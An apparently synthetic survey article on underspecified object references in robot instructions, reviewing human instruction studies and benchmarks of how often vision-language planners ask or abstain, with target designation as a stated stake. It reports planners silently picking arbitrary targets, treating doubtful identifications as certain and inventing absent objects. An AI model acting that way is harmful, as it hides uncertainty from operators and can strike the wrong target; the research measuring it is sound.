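# Underspecified referents in language-guided robots and how often they are resolved wrongly

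## When a description fits more than one object

People who give robots instructions in ordinary language mostly identify objects by describing them, as in "the cup", "the box on the left" or "the vehicle by the wall". This works if exactly one object fits the description. Suppose an operator tells a wheeled robot to drive to the vehicle by the wall, meaning a white van, but a white pickup truck is there too. The words alone don't determine which vehicle the operator means, and the robot still has to do something.

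A mistake that causes a short detour in a storage yard can kill people in target designation, which means telling a weapon system or its crew which object to engage. Researchers have measured how often robots and the models inside them misinterpret ambiguous instructions. Their figures vary widely, partly because studies use similar names for different measures.

### Counting the objects that fit

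A referring expression is a phrase meant to pick out the object the speaker has in mind, called the referent. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1994) defines when such a phrase succeeds. The paper is about programs that produce descriptions, so it takes the speaker's perspective. A description succeeds if all its properties are true of the referent and every other object the hearer is attending to lacks at least one of them. For example, suppose the referent is a small black dog next to a large white dog and a small black cat. "The black dog" succeeds because "black" rules out the white dog and "dog" rules out the cat. But if a speaker in a yard means a van and says "the vehicle by the wall" when a pickup is also by the wall, the description fails because neither "vehicle" nor "by the wall" rules out the pickup.

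A robot is on the other side of the exchange. It does not know r, so all it can do is count. Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, the paper that introduced the Japanese benchmark JAG-D, state the listener's test:

R(u, I) = { b ∈ B(I) : φ(u, I, b) = 1 }

Here u is the instruction, I is the image, B(I) is the set of image regions that might be the target, and φ equals 1 when region b satisfies the instruction. The candidate set R contains all objects in the scene that fit the description as worded. An instruction is referentially ambiguous when R has more than one member and the speaker means a particular one. For the operator's instruction, R has two members.

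The count depends on whether it includes objects outside the camera's view and whether it takes earlier conversation into account. A third vehicle behind the building may also stand by a wall and may be the one the operator means, but a test run on the robot's camera image leaves it out. If the operator has been talking about the van for five minutes, a human listener would hardly consider the pickup. *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, 2026) accordingly uses "candidate set" for the objects that remain plausible after everything said so far, so its sets usually shrink as a dialogue goes on. The definition above is stricter, since it uses only the wording and the scene.

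### Where the extra candidates come from

The van and the pickup are the simplest case, in which several objects belong to the same class. "Pass me the mug" fails in the same way when there are two mugs on the table.

An adjective helps only if it separates the candidates. "The white vehicle" doesn't tell the operator which vehicle is meant, because both are white. Relative adjectives are also difficult because they have no fixed threshold. If two lorries of slightly different size stand next to a small pickup, "the large truck" may fit both lorries, whereas "the largest truck" fits one. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Ambi3D benchmark, makes the same distinction between "large" and "largest".

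Spatial words can be ambiguous in two ways. Some depend on viewpoint. If the robot and operator face each other across the yard, "the vehicle on the left" is the van for one and the pickup for the other. The formal test misses this ambiguity because the robot's own camera image shows exactly one vehicle on the left, so the instruction looks clear and the robot drives to the wrong one. Other spatial words have no sharp limit. If the van is one metre from the wall and the pickup is four metres away, whether the candidate set has one member or two depends on how far "by" extends, which nobody has defined. The spatial category of Ding and colleagues covers only viewpoint, and they give "the chair by the window" as an example of a clear phrase.

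The remaining source of ambiguity is pronouns and omitted nouns. In "drive to it", "it" could refer to almost any candidate object, and in Japanese a speaker can leave the object out and say only "pass". The missing information has to come from earlier conversation or a gesture. A program can flag "drive to it" from the words alone, but to flag "the vehicle by the wall" it must find and count the vehicles in the picture.

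### Cases that resemble ambiguity

If no vehicle stands by the wall, the instruction has a missing referent. The robot should still not act, but asking "which one?" would make no sense. On Bertrand Russell's analysis, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004), "the F is G" makes three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and something that is F is G. The first claim is false when no vehicle is there, and the second is false when both the van and the pickup are. "An F is G" doesn't claim uniqueness, so an operator who says "park next to a vehicle by the wall" lets the robot choose either one.

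The words "the" and "a" do not reliably show whether a speaker means one particular object. Philosophers and linguists still dispute how much these words contribute to the meaning of a sentence, and speakers use them loosely. Someone who shouts "get behind the vehicle by the wall" in a hailstorm probably does not care which vehicle it is, so if two vehicles fit the description, neither choice would be wrong. A benchmark that labels instructions as ambiguous only by counting matching objects will therefore include some that no sensible person would ask about.

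Plurals and vague verbs are also separate matters. "The vehicles by the wall" fits two objects and refers to both. "Deal with the van" makes the object clear but leaves the action open.

### What a robot can do with two candidates

When a description fits both a van and a pickup, the robot can ask a clarification question, which is intended to reduce the candidate set to one ("the van or the pickup?"). It can also decline, with or without a reason. Asking, declining and reporting the problem all count as abstention, which means withholding the action. Alternatively, the robot can pick a vehicle and announce the choice ("driving to the van"), or it can make a silent pick, acting on one candidate without telling the user that others fit.

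*RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) sorts answers to ambiguous questions about photographs along similar lines. When asked for the colour of "the bus" in a picture of three, a system gives an explicit answer if it asks which bus is meant or describes them all. Saying that the bus in the middle is blue is an implicit answer, since the wording gives the listener a chance to object. Saying only that the bus is red is classed as high risk. Four people from outside the project each answered 25 of these questions, and 91% of their answers were explicit, split evenly between asking and describing every candidate. A robot has fewer options, because it cannot drive to several vehicles at once, and announcing its choice helps only if the operator hears it in time to object.

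A robot can also raise a false alarm, which means it asks or abstains even though the instruction fits exactly one object. A robot that questions every instruction never makes a silent pick, but its owner will soon stop using it.

Silent picks are hard to measure because they can be right by luck. If the robot drives to the van without asking, and the van was the vehicle meant, an observer can't tell whether it understood the instruction or guessed. A system that chooses at random among n candidates picks the intended one with probability 1/n. Its wrong-pick rate, the share of silent picks that land on an unintended object, is therefore 1 − 1/n, which is one half for two vehicles and two thirds for three. Suppose one in five test instructions is ambiguous between two objects, and a system follows every clear instruction correctly but picks at random on the ambiguous ones without noticing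 the ambiguity. If the test records only whether the robot reached the right object, that system scores 90% on average.

Models also tend to pick large or central objects. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, described a single object in response to one of these ambiguous questions, Testoni and colleagues found that it had chosen the largest or most central one 77.5% of the time, against 44.5% for a random choice. Two other models leaned the same way. All three are old by now, but this kind of bias still matters for measurement, because it makes a system's wrong-pick rate depend partly on how the intended referents were chosen. A biased system will be wrong less than half the time if speakers also tend to mean the big object in the middle, but more than half the time if the people building the test make the smaller object at the edge the intended one.

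This rate also covers only silent picks. The share of ambiguous instructions that end at the wrong object without warning is this rate multiplied by the share that the system answers with a silent pick. If the system answers 80% of ambiguous instructions with a silent pick and half of those picks are wrong, 40% of ambiguous instructions end at the wrong object without warning.

### The systems under test

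The experiments involve three kinds of system, which have different options. A visual grounding model takes an image and a phrase and locates the object the phrase describes, usually by drawing a box around it or marking its outline. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. In robots it often serves as the planner, writing steps that other software executes. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements directly.

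A VLM planner outputs text, so it can ask a question as easily as it can produce a plan. A standard grounding model can't ask, and neither can a VLA unless its builders add a way to do so. When a description fits several objects, a planner that picks one without asking could have asked, whereas a grounding model's design only allows it to return a box.

That design comes from the data. RefCOCO, one of the standard datasets for training and scoring grounding models, contains 142,209 expressions for 50,000 objects in 19,994 images, according to *Semantic-Spatial Discriminability Enhancement for Generalized Visual Grounding* (2026). *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) describes the two-player game that produced the phrases. One player saw a picture with an object marked and wrote a phrase for it. The other saw the picture and the phrase, and clicked on the object. Many of the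 pictures show several people or several things of the same class, so a phrase could have fit more than one of them, but the writer's task was to describe only the marked object.

RefCOCOg, a sister dataset, added a check in which other workers clicked on the object each phrase described. If the click missed the intended object, a new phrase was collected. This check tends to remove phrases that fit two objects. It presumably misses some, since a worker choosing between two candidates will click on the right one about half the time. The phrase then enters the dataset with a single box, as though it had been clear.

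Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GREx*, describe the single-target assumption, "one expression, one object", as a de facto rule of the field. Many earlier grounding systems detected all the objects in the image, compared each with the phrase and returned the best match. If such a system scores the van 0.91 and the pickup 0.90, it returns only the van, and its output omits the near-tie that the operator needs to know about.

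Ding and colleagues built a dataset, gRefCOCO, that drops the assumption that each phrase refers to exactly one object. It adds phrases for several objects and phrases for none. This is an improvement, but the phrases for several objects are of the type "everyone except the kid in white", where the speaker wants all of them. A model trained on such phrases learns that the right answer may be two boxes. It is not trained on cases where the speaker wants one object but the description fits two.

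A model that is good at finding single targets can still be poor at listing candidates. Inadumi and colleagues tested 18 current VLMs on 1,249 dialogues that open with an ambiguous request, and told the models to return every plausible object. They scored the answers by F1, which is high only when a model names most of the true candidates and few false ones. Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was the best of the 18 at finding single targets but scored only 0.441 on candidate sets. A much smaller relative, Qwen3 VL 4B, scored 0.542, and the best result, from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, was 0.649. The models typically left out true candidates more often than they included false ones. Some also narrowed the set too early, while the request was still ambiguous. Models in 2026 therefore still tend to settle on a best match even when told to list every candidate, and larger models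 do not reliably avoid this error.

### An older program that declined

*Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (Winograd, 1970), an MIT doctoral thesis, presented SHRDLU, a program that took typed English commands for a simulated robot arm and a table of toy blocks. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample dialogue in which the user types "grasp the pyramid" when the scene contains three pyramids. The program replies "I DON'T UNDERSTAND WHICH PYRAMID YOU MEAN" and does not move the arm. The reply is a statement of the problem rather than a question, and the user has to work out what to add.

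Elsewhere in the dialogue, the program simply complies when told to pick up "a big red block". When "it" could refer to either of two blocks, the program states which one it assumes the user means and carries on. When it cannot settle the sense of "on top of", it offers two readings and asks the user to choose. When "the pyramid" comes up again, just after the program has mentioned a blue one in the box, the program assumes the user means that one and answers without saying the phrase is unclear.

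Winograd had programmed in the rule that "the" signals a specific object in the speaker's mind. He could enforce it because the program stored its entire world as a list of facts, so counting the pyramids took one query. A robot in a yard has to find the vehicles in a camera image before it can count them, which is part of the difficulty. When Inadumi and colleagues gave some of their open-weight models the correct candidates along with the picture, all of them scored higher.

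## Records of how people word instructions to robots

Four studies report how often people leave something unclear when they instruct or question a robot, with figures of 17%, 21%, 32.4% and 64%. The first two mainly concern how many objects fit a description, though a program rather than a person judged the 21%. The 32.4% covers questions that nobody could answer, for various reasons. The 64% concerns whether speakers told the robot the right place to look.

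### Instructions to pick something up

In *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation* (2023), Nishikawa, Aoyama and colleagues at Sony asked 15 volunteers to write one pick-and-place instruction for each of 20 simulated scenes, 300 in total. Each scene had six to eight household objects on a desk. The team told the volunteers to make the target uniquely identifiable. An experienced annotator then read all the instructions and marked 51 (17%) as ambiguous.

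That 17% combines two faults. In 31 instructions the description fitted several objects, as "pick the bottle up" does when three bottles are in view. In 24 the speaker described the target wrongly, as in "pick up the cat" when the only animal in view is a dog. These counts add up to 55, so four of the 51 faulty instructions had both faults. Only the first fault is referential ambiguity, and it affected 10% of the 300 instructions. This 10% is the closest published measure of how often the candidate set holds more than one object. It depends on one annotator's reading, and a stricter or more lenient annotator would have reached a different number.

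Nishikawa and colleagues also cite an earlier figure of 21%, from *Interactively Picking Real-World Objects with Unconstrained Spoken Language Instructions* (Hatori, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2017). Hatori's team photographed boxes of household objects, about 20 per picture, and paid crowd workers to write instructions for picking them out. The system accepts speech, but these instructions were typed. The workers had to identify each object without ambiguity while writing as casually as they would to friends. For the test set, the team read through the instructions and removed unsuitable ones, including some that did not properly specify the target, which left 898.

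The system, rather than a person, classified each of the 898 instructions by whether more than one object fitted it. It scored how well each object matched the instruction, and treated the instruction as ambiguous if a second object scored within a set margin of the best one. This happened in 21% of cases. Nishikawa and colleagues cite this figure and write that the instructions were "judged" to have several candidates, which a reader could easily take to mean that a person judged them.

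A near-tie in the scores can mean that two objects fit the description, or only that the system is bad at telling them apart. The system could also be confident and wrong, as when a worker wrote "black box" for an all-black box and the system chose a black and orange one. Still, the top-scoring object was the right one less often in cases flagged as near-ties (63.6%) than in the others (94.9%). But the rate of flagging depends on the system as much as on the speakers. When Hatori and colleagues moved to a real robot arm with seven new speakers, the robot asked 44 clarification questions in 97 trials, or nearly one for every two. The team blames a drop in accuracy on changes in lighting and camera position, which probably produced some of the extra questions too.

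### Requests from memory and questions about a home

In both of those studies the speakers were looking at the objects. Dogan, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested people who had to rely on memory. Ten people watched a video walk-through of a cluttered home, then saw pictures of eight objects and told a robot to fetch each one. The team intentionally made it impossible to memorise where everything was, to imitate someone who has forgotten where they left a mug.

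Of the 80 requests, 29 gave the correct room and place. Another 22 gave an ambiguous place, such as "on a shelf" in a home with shelves in several rooms. Of the rest, 16 gave a wrong place and 13 gave none. The last three groups make up the 64%.

This figure counts places, so it doesn't show how many objects each request could fit. "Bring me the blue teapot" gives no place and would fall within the 64%, yet it fits exactly one object if the home has only one blue teapot. The 16 requests with a wrong place, a fifth of the total, are more worrying than the ambiguous ones. If an operator remembers leaving the van by the north wall, but a colleague has since moved it to the gate and parked a pickup by the wall, "the vehicle by the north wall" fits only the pickup. A robot that counts candidates perfectly would find one and drive to it without asking.

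In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people without relevant expertise to write questions, rather than commands, for a robot. Each person watched five indoor videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone moving through the rooms and wrote two questions about each, which gave 500 questions. Two trained annotators then tried to answer every question from the video. If both concluded that they couldn't, the question counted as one on which a robot should abstain. A third annotator reviewed the cases where the first two gave conflicting answers, and any that remained unresolved also counted. In total, 162 questions (32.4%) met one of these criteria.

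An unclear referent is one of five causes that Wu and colleagues list. A question can also require physical action ("What is inside the box?"), ask about something the video doesn't show ("Who put the vase on the table?"), assume something false, or depend on taste. They report only a combined total of 32.4% for all five, so the share of questions with an unclear referent could be anywhere below that. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, doesn't show the share either, because its writers produced equal numbers of questions for each cause.

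Wu and colleagues also observed that participants with more education wrote more precise questions and that older participants were often vaguer. They give no figures for either pattern, and only 11 of the 50 participants were over 35. If the age pattern holds, an older group would have produced a higher total.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

The mean of the four figures, 33.6%, is not the rate of ambiguity in any actual group of instructions. A request that omits the room and a question about who moved a vase are different failures, and combining them does not measure how often two vehicles fit "the vehicle by the wall".

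Even the two studies of pick-up instructions can't be pooled. How often a short description fails depends largely on the number of lookalikes in the scene. For example, "the vehicle" is nearly always ambiguous in a full car park but never in a yard with a single vehicle. In both studies, the researchers chose the number of lookalikes. Hatori and colleagues put several objects of the same kind in their boxes so that a name alone would not be enough, while Nishikawa and colleagues drew six to eight objects at random from a set of 60.

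The researchers also told people to be clear, so the 10% and 21% are rates for speakers who were trying to avoid ambiguity. An operator who is busy or in a hurry may well do worse.

Operators may also have good reason to take less care. Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, follow the psychologist Herbert Clark in assuming that two people working together try to keep their joint effort low. On this view, an instruction can be left incomplete if completing it would take more effort than answering a question about it. An operator can then reasonably say "the vehicle by the wall" and wait for "which one?", provided the robot asks such questions.

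This account doesn't explain why the volunteers failed when they were told to be unambiguous and could expect no question back. The examples suggest that one reason is faulty memory, as in the requests for objects in the home, and another is that speakers have their own sense of which objects count as candidates. Hatori and colleagues noticed, from cases like the black box, that people often ignore objects with only a patch of a colour when another object is almost entirely that colour. The person who wrote "black box" saw one candidate, while a listener who accepts any box with black on it finds two. Similarly, an operator who thinks of a pickup as a truck might consider the van the only "vehicle" around. These explanations were made after the fact from single cases, and neither study set out to test them.

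### How often listeners ask

Another way to look for unclear instructions is to count how often listeners ask about them. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ambiguous kitchen tasks, states that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of instruction-following exchanges. Both figures come from *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024), which cites three earlier works for the range. The oldest is *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, 2001).

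The 11% figure comes from CoDraw, a collection of 9,993 online games between pairs of people. In each game, one player sees a clip-art scene and describes it by text message, and the other tries to rebuild it without seeing it. Madureira and Schlangen (2023) classified everything the second player wrote and found 8,807 requests to clarify an instruction, which is 11.36% of that player's messages. The two players take turns, so these requests make up about 5.7% of all messages in the game.

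Other researchers usually divide by the total number of turns by all speakers. Benotti and Blackburn (2021) compare four collections of human dialogue this way in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*.

| Conversations | Turns | Clarification requests, as a share of all turns | Share of those requests about what the speaker meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation and meetings | 10,466 | 3.1% | 47% |
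| Booking travel by phone | 2,098 | 4.6% | 40% |
| Building a model plane face to face | 3,962 | 5.8% | 50% |
| Guiding a partner through a 3D game | 11,350 | 6.8% | 32% |

Dividing by both players' messages gives CoDraw a rate of 5.7%, close to the rate for the model plane. People do seem to ask more when following instructions than when chatting, but the rate is about twice as high rather than nearly three times. The rest of the gap between 4% and 11% appears to come from dividing by only one player's messages.

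Few of these requests are about which object the speaker meant. The last column of the table covers problems in working out the speaker's meaning, which include not knowing a word as well as not finding the right object. Multiplying the two percentages in each row shows that requests about these problems make up between 1.5% and 2.9% of turns. In CoDraw, the players asked most often about how objects were positioned relative to each other and where they belonged in the scene. They asked less often which person or object the speaker meant.

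The count of clarification questions also depends on who labels them. Madureira and Schlangen report that two teams labelled the same 509 Minecraft building games, and one classed 26.36% of utterances as clarification questions while the other classed 18.64%.

Benotti and Blackburn suggest several reasons why rates differ between tasks. They expect listeners to ask more when the speaker knows things the listener doesn't, when the listener can see straight away that an instruction has failed, when the speaker is watching, and when a mistake can't be undone. In the 3D game, which had the highest rate of the four, players knew they would lose some of their pay for pressing a wrong button or putting something in the wrong cabinet. The explanation is plausible, but the four collections differ in too many ways to show which factor matters. The stakes were also low in all four, nobody was choosing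 a target, and the listener was always a person.

Judging a robot against people requires knowing the share of ambiguous instructions after which a person asks a question or otherwise abstains. A count of questions can't give this share because it doesn't include the ambiguous instructions that the listener didn't ask about. A listener who asks after one instruction in twenty may be asking about every ambiguous instruction or only half of them.

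Wu and colleagues measured how often people abstained from answering questions in their benchmark. When a question fitted several objects, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with more than one, people correctly abstained 88.55% of the time. They abstained on 99.10% of the questions that asked for information the video didn't contain, so unclear referents are harder to notice than missing information, even for people. The 88.55% figure doesn't count the times people abstained on questions that could be answered.

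This is close to the result from Testoni and colleagues, where 91% of people's answers were explicit. But that 91% includes answers that describe every candidate, which Wu and colleagues don't count as abstaining. In both tests, the researchers chose or wrote the questions to be ambiguous, and participants lost nothing by asking for more detail.

People are much less consistent about whether to ask for clarification in the middle of a task. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, showed three people the conversation so far and the half-built picture at 90 moments from CoDraw games. Each had to decide what to do next and whether to ask for clarification first. The original player had asked in half of these moments, while one of the three asked in 36% and another in 85%. Agreement between pairs averaged 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by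 chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.06 when the original player's decisions were included.

Madureira and Schlangen also compared the three people's decisions with the original player's, and the average F1 score was 0.51. The paper describes this as not much better than the 0.41 that trained models had reached on CoDraw, but the comparison is unfair to the models because a high score is easier to reach on the sample the people were given. Half the moments in that sample contain a request, so asking at random half the time would score about 0.5, and the three people predicted the original decisions roughly as well as random guessing would. In the full set of games, where about one message in nine is a request, a system that always asked would score only 0.2.

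This was a small pilot, its participants read other people's games rather than playing, and not all the moments involved two matching objects. Still, the disagreement is large, possibly because wrong guesses are easy to correct in these games. A player who puts the wrong tree in the picture can move it later, and the player giving instructions can look at the picture once and point out mistakes. Some people guess while others ask, and in 59% of the CoDraw games the second player never asked for clarification.

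A robot that drives to the wrong vehicle can't always correct its mistake as easily as a CoDraw player can, so the players' habits are a poor standard for it. They are also a poor source of labels, because if a test counted a model as wrong whenever its decision about whether to ask differed from one player's, most people would also be wrong about half the time.

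## Giving planners an ambiguous instruction and seeing whether they ask

Researchers can write instructions that each fit several objects and count how often a model declines to act. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) does this for VLM planners. Its benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions, and the right response to every instruction is to abstain. In 420 of the instructions, the referring expression fits more than one object. The six VLMs in the main comparison abstained on only 2.6% of these and produced a plan for the rest.

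In this test, the planner gets one still image and one instruction, with no earlier conversation, and writes what it would do, but no robot carries it out.

### Making the instructions

The images come from five existing collections of robot-camera and first-person pictures, 250 from each. Most show indoor scenes with objects a robot could handle. To turn the images into instructions, Yeke and colleagues first had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fill in a form for each one. The form listed the visible objects, with their colour, material, size, state and location, and a few everyday objects that were absent and would look out of place.

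A rule-based program then searched the form. If it found several objects of one class and the listed attributes did not single one out, it recorded them as ambiguous. Finally, it used 27 templates for ambiguous referents to turn them into instructions. One template is "pick up the" followed by the objects' shared colour and class, so a scene with two red bowls gives "pick up the red bowl".

The same procedure produced seven other kinds of instruction. Some name an object that isn't there, leave out the object or place ("move that over there") or depend on taste ("hand me my favorite drink"). Others are physically impossible, require a sense the robot lacks, contradict themselves or rest on a false assumption, such as an instruction to turn off a monitor that is already off. Yeke and colleagues kept at most one instruction of each kind per image, so the 420 ambiguous instructions come from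 420 different images. The program therefore found usable lookalikes in about a third of the scenes.

Fixed rules let anyone trace why an instruction received its label, but an error in the form can make the label wrong. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed two red bowls where there was one, "pick up the red bowl" would count as ambiguous, and a planner that correctly picked up the bowl would lose a point. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that templates produce less varied wording than a language model writing freely.

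### How often the planners abstained

Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, read each answer and classed it as acting or abstaining. To check this judge, four people independently labelled 200 answers. They agreed on 180 and settled the rest by discussion, labelling 147 as acting and 53 as abstaining. GPT-5.4 Mini matched 97.5% of their labels, the best result among four candidate judges. The table gives GPT-5.4 Mini's counts for the main comparison by Yeke and colleagues.

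| Model | Abstained, ambiguous referent (of 420) | Abstained, missing referent (of 1,250) | Abstained, all categories (of 6,069) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (0.0%) | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6 (1.4%) | 23.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 8 (1.9%) | 31.7% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 (2.4%) | 59.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 (3.8%) | 47.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 (6.0%) | 75.2% | 39.0% |
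| All six pooled | 65 of 2,520 (2.6%) | 41.3% | 20.5% |

Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 is the only one of the six models built specifically for planning robot actions, and it did no better on ambiguous referents than the general-purpose models.

The order of the three models with six to ten abstentions means little, because the judge's errors alone could produce counts that high. Its scores on the 200 checked answers imply that it mistook 2% of acting answers (three of 147) for abstentions. At that rate, it would record about eight false abstentions in 420 answers. It evidently makes fewer such errors on some answers, since it recorded no abstentions for GPT-5.4. That result is also unlikely to be chance. A model that abstained on even 1% of such instructions would get through 420 without abstaining only about once in 70 attempts.

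The gap between ambiguous and missing referents is much too large to be explained by the judge's errors. A likely explanation is that a planner looking for a rubber duck in a scene without one finds nothing to act on, whereas a planner looking for a bottle finds one and can act without looking further. To detect the ambiguity, it would have to check for a second bottle.

The wording of an ambiguous instruction also affects how often planners abstain. The program wrote "my favorite drink" instructions only for scenes with several objects of the same class, so these also leave several candidates. The six models abstained on 25% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER on 60.3%, compared with 1.9% when the instruction was ambiguous but mentioned no preference. The word "favorite" makes it clear that information is missing, whereas "the bottle" sounds complete.

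Claude Sonnet 4.6 had filled in the forms, listing two or more matching objects in each of the 420 scenes. When Yeke and colleagues gave it the same scenes as a planner, it abstained only ten times. At least for this model, an inability to recognize the matching objects does not explain the failures well.

### What they did instead

GPT-5.4 acted on 5,289 of the 6,069 instructions. Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe what went wrong in each case and group the descriptions. The largest group, arbitrary target selection, has 964 cases in which the planner picks one plausible object without asking and treats the choice as certain. In their example, the planner moves the wooden block on the right although the instruction doesn't specify a block.

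At least 544 of the 964 cases come from outside the ambiguous-referent category, which has only 420 instructions. Many of these probably come from instructions like "move that over there", where the planner also has to choose an object. In another 702 cases GPT-5.4 treated a doubtful identification as confirmed, and in 430 it made up an object. Another 90 were substitutions, such as handing over a toy apple when there was no identifiable real one. If an operator asked for a van that had already left the yard, this kind of error would send the robot to the pickup truck. The counts are rough because a model assigned the labels and some groups have very similar definitions.

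Model size made almost no difference within the GPT-5.4 family. The full model abstained on none of the 420 ambiguous instructions, Mini on two, and Nano, the smallest, on three.

Reasoning effort, or how much a model works through a problem before answering, had a less consistent effect. Yeke and colleagues conclude that more reasoning reduces abstention, perhaps because it helps a model plan around the obstacle. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of all instructions with reasoning turned off and 9.8% at the highest setting. For missing referents, the rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6%. But for ambiguous referents, abstentions rose from two to seven out of 420. That increase could easily be chance, so these figures don't support the conclusion for ambiguous referents. They do show that longer reasoning didn't fix the problem, since the model still abstained on only 1.7% of ambiguous instructions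 at the highest setting.

### Whether the planners should have asked

The standard prompt in this test told the model that it was a robot that could see, handle objects and move around, but did not list talking to the user among its abilities. It also told the model to be "concise and action-oriented" and to state what it would do to complete the task. A model that follows such a prompt closely has little reason to ask questions. The 2.6% figure therefore applies to planners told to act, and a company that deploys a robot could write a different prompt. But the models abstained in 41.3% of cases with missing referents under the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the whole difference.

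The result also doesn't show how many of the planners' choices were silent, because Yeke and colleagues instruct the judge to count any concrete plan as acting, even if the planner mentions a doubt or states an assumption. "I will grasp the nearest bowl" counts as acting, although a user who hears it may have time to object. However, a full plan that includes a clarification question counts as abstention.

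A more basic difficulty is that some candidates may be interchangeable, like two identical red bowls. The benchmark's program wrote ambiguous-referent instructions for 420 images. It wrote "favorite" instructions, which require the lookalikes to differ in at least one visible attribute, for 242. In many of the other 178 or so images, the form may have recorded no difference between the objects. The templates have other requirements that could explain part of the gap, so 178 is only a rough guide to how often candidates are interchangeable.

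The planners would still rarely abstain if those images were removed. Even if 178 of the 420 instructions needed no question and all 65 abstentions fell on the other 242, the pooled abstention rate would be only 4.5%.

RoboAbstention can show that a planner chose a bowl without asking, but it can't measure how often the planner chose the wrong one. A program wrote the instructions, so there was no intended bowl to compare the choice with.

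### The same weakness in answering questions

Two other benchmarks ask models questions about pictures or video instead of giving them commands. AbstainEQA, which Wu and colleagues built after their survey of people's questions, has 1,636 questions that call for abstention and 1,636 that can be answered. The models see frames from a walk through a building. People abstained on 88.55% of the questions that fit several objects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on none, GPT-5 on 3.66%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.40%, GPT-4o on 5.86%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, on 10.62%.

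These rates are close to RoboAbstention's, and the contrast between categories is similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 86.30% of questions that asked for information the video didn't contain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and hardly abstained on anything.

Testoni and colleagues found much higher rates with their 500 ambiguous questions about photographs. GPT-4o, the best of eight models, explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity 43.3% of the time. When models acknowledged ambiguity, they always described several candidates and never asked which one the user meant, whereas people did so about half the time. Wu and colleagues instructed their judge to count an answer that offers several possibilities as a failure to abstain. This probably explains part of the difference between GPT-4o's 43.3% and its 5.86% in Wu and colleagues' test, although the questions and images also differ.

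For a robot, which can't drive to both vehicles, the lower figure is more relevant.

The photographs provide more evidence that models can notice several candidates and still choose one. When Testoni and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, 69% of its responses mentioned more than one candidate, but its final answers rarely acknowledged the ambiguity. The best of the three models tested this way did so in only 16.1% of its final answers.

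The layout of the picture has a large effect on how GPT-4o responds. In a separate set of 45 generated images, Testoni and colleagues placed two people of similar size at similar distances from the centre and asked what "the person" was wearing. GPT-4o described both people in all but one of these images, and in all 20 real photographs arranged the same way. Its failures on ordinary photographs therefore seem to depend on one candidate standing out, and vehicles in a yard will rarely be placed as evenly as the people in these images.

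The good results disappeared when the question included an adjective that couldn't be judged from the picture, such as "What is the assertive person wearing?" The models then usually described one person, most often the one who fitted a social stereotype. Such an adjective can make results worse because it gives a model a reason to choose someone without indicating whom the speaker meant.

All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but newer open-weight models also tend not to ask. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, each with about eight billion parameters, on 300 ambiguous questions about images. Without special instructions, the models almost never asked for clarification.

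### What happens when the prompt allows abstention

Yeke and colleagues also tested three changes to the prompt, using 1,000 of their instructions and two models. The first, which they call defensive prompting, tells the planner that it may abstain and lists when it should, including when several objects fit the instruction. The second gives nine worked examples, eight of which end in abstention. The third combines the two.

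| Prompt | Abstained, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Abstained, GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Rules for abstaining | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

These rates combine all eight categories. If the sample had the same mix as the full benchmark, it would contain only about 70 ambiguous referents, too few to affect the totals much. The appendix gives results by category mostly as ranges. For Gemini Robotics ER, the rates with any of the new prompts were usually between 84% and 100%, and the eight category rates averaged 95% with the combined prompt. Even if the other seven categories all reached 100%, the rate for ambiguous referents must have been at least 56% to produce that average, a large improvement on 1.9%.

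The rate for ambiguous referents is less clear for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose category average of 83% with the combined prompt is compatible with almost any value. That average weights each category equally, while the 88.6% weights each instruction equally. Since the average is lower, the model probably did worse on the small categories than on the large ones. The three smallest are physically impossible tasks, subjective preferences and ambiguous referents. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on all the subjective preferences, so the weak results were probably in one or both of the other two.

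The prompts also help the models a lot. Their rules closely follow the benchmark's eight categories, and one worked example has an ambiguous referent, with two similar bottles next to a plate. Ordinary users will give instructions that fail in ways no prompt lists.

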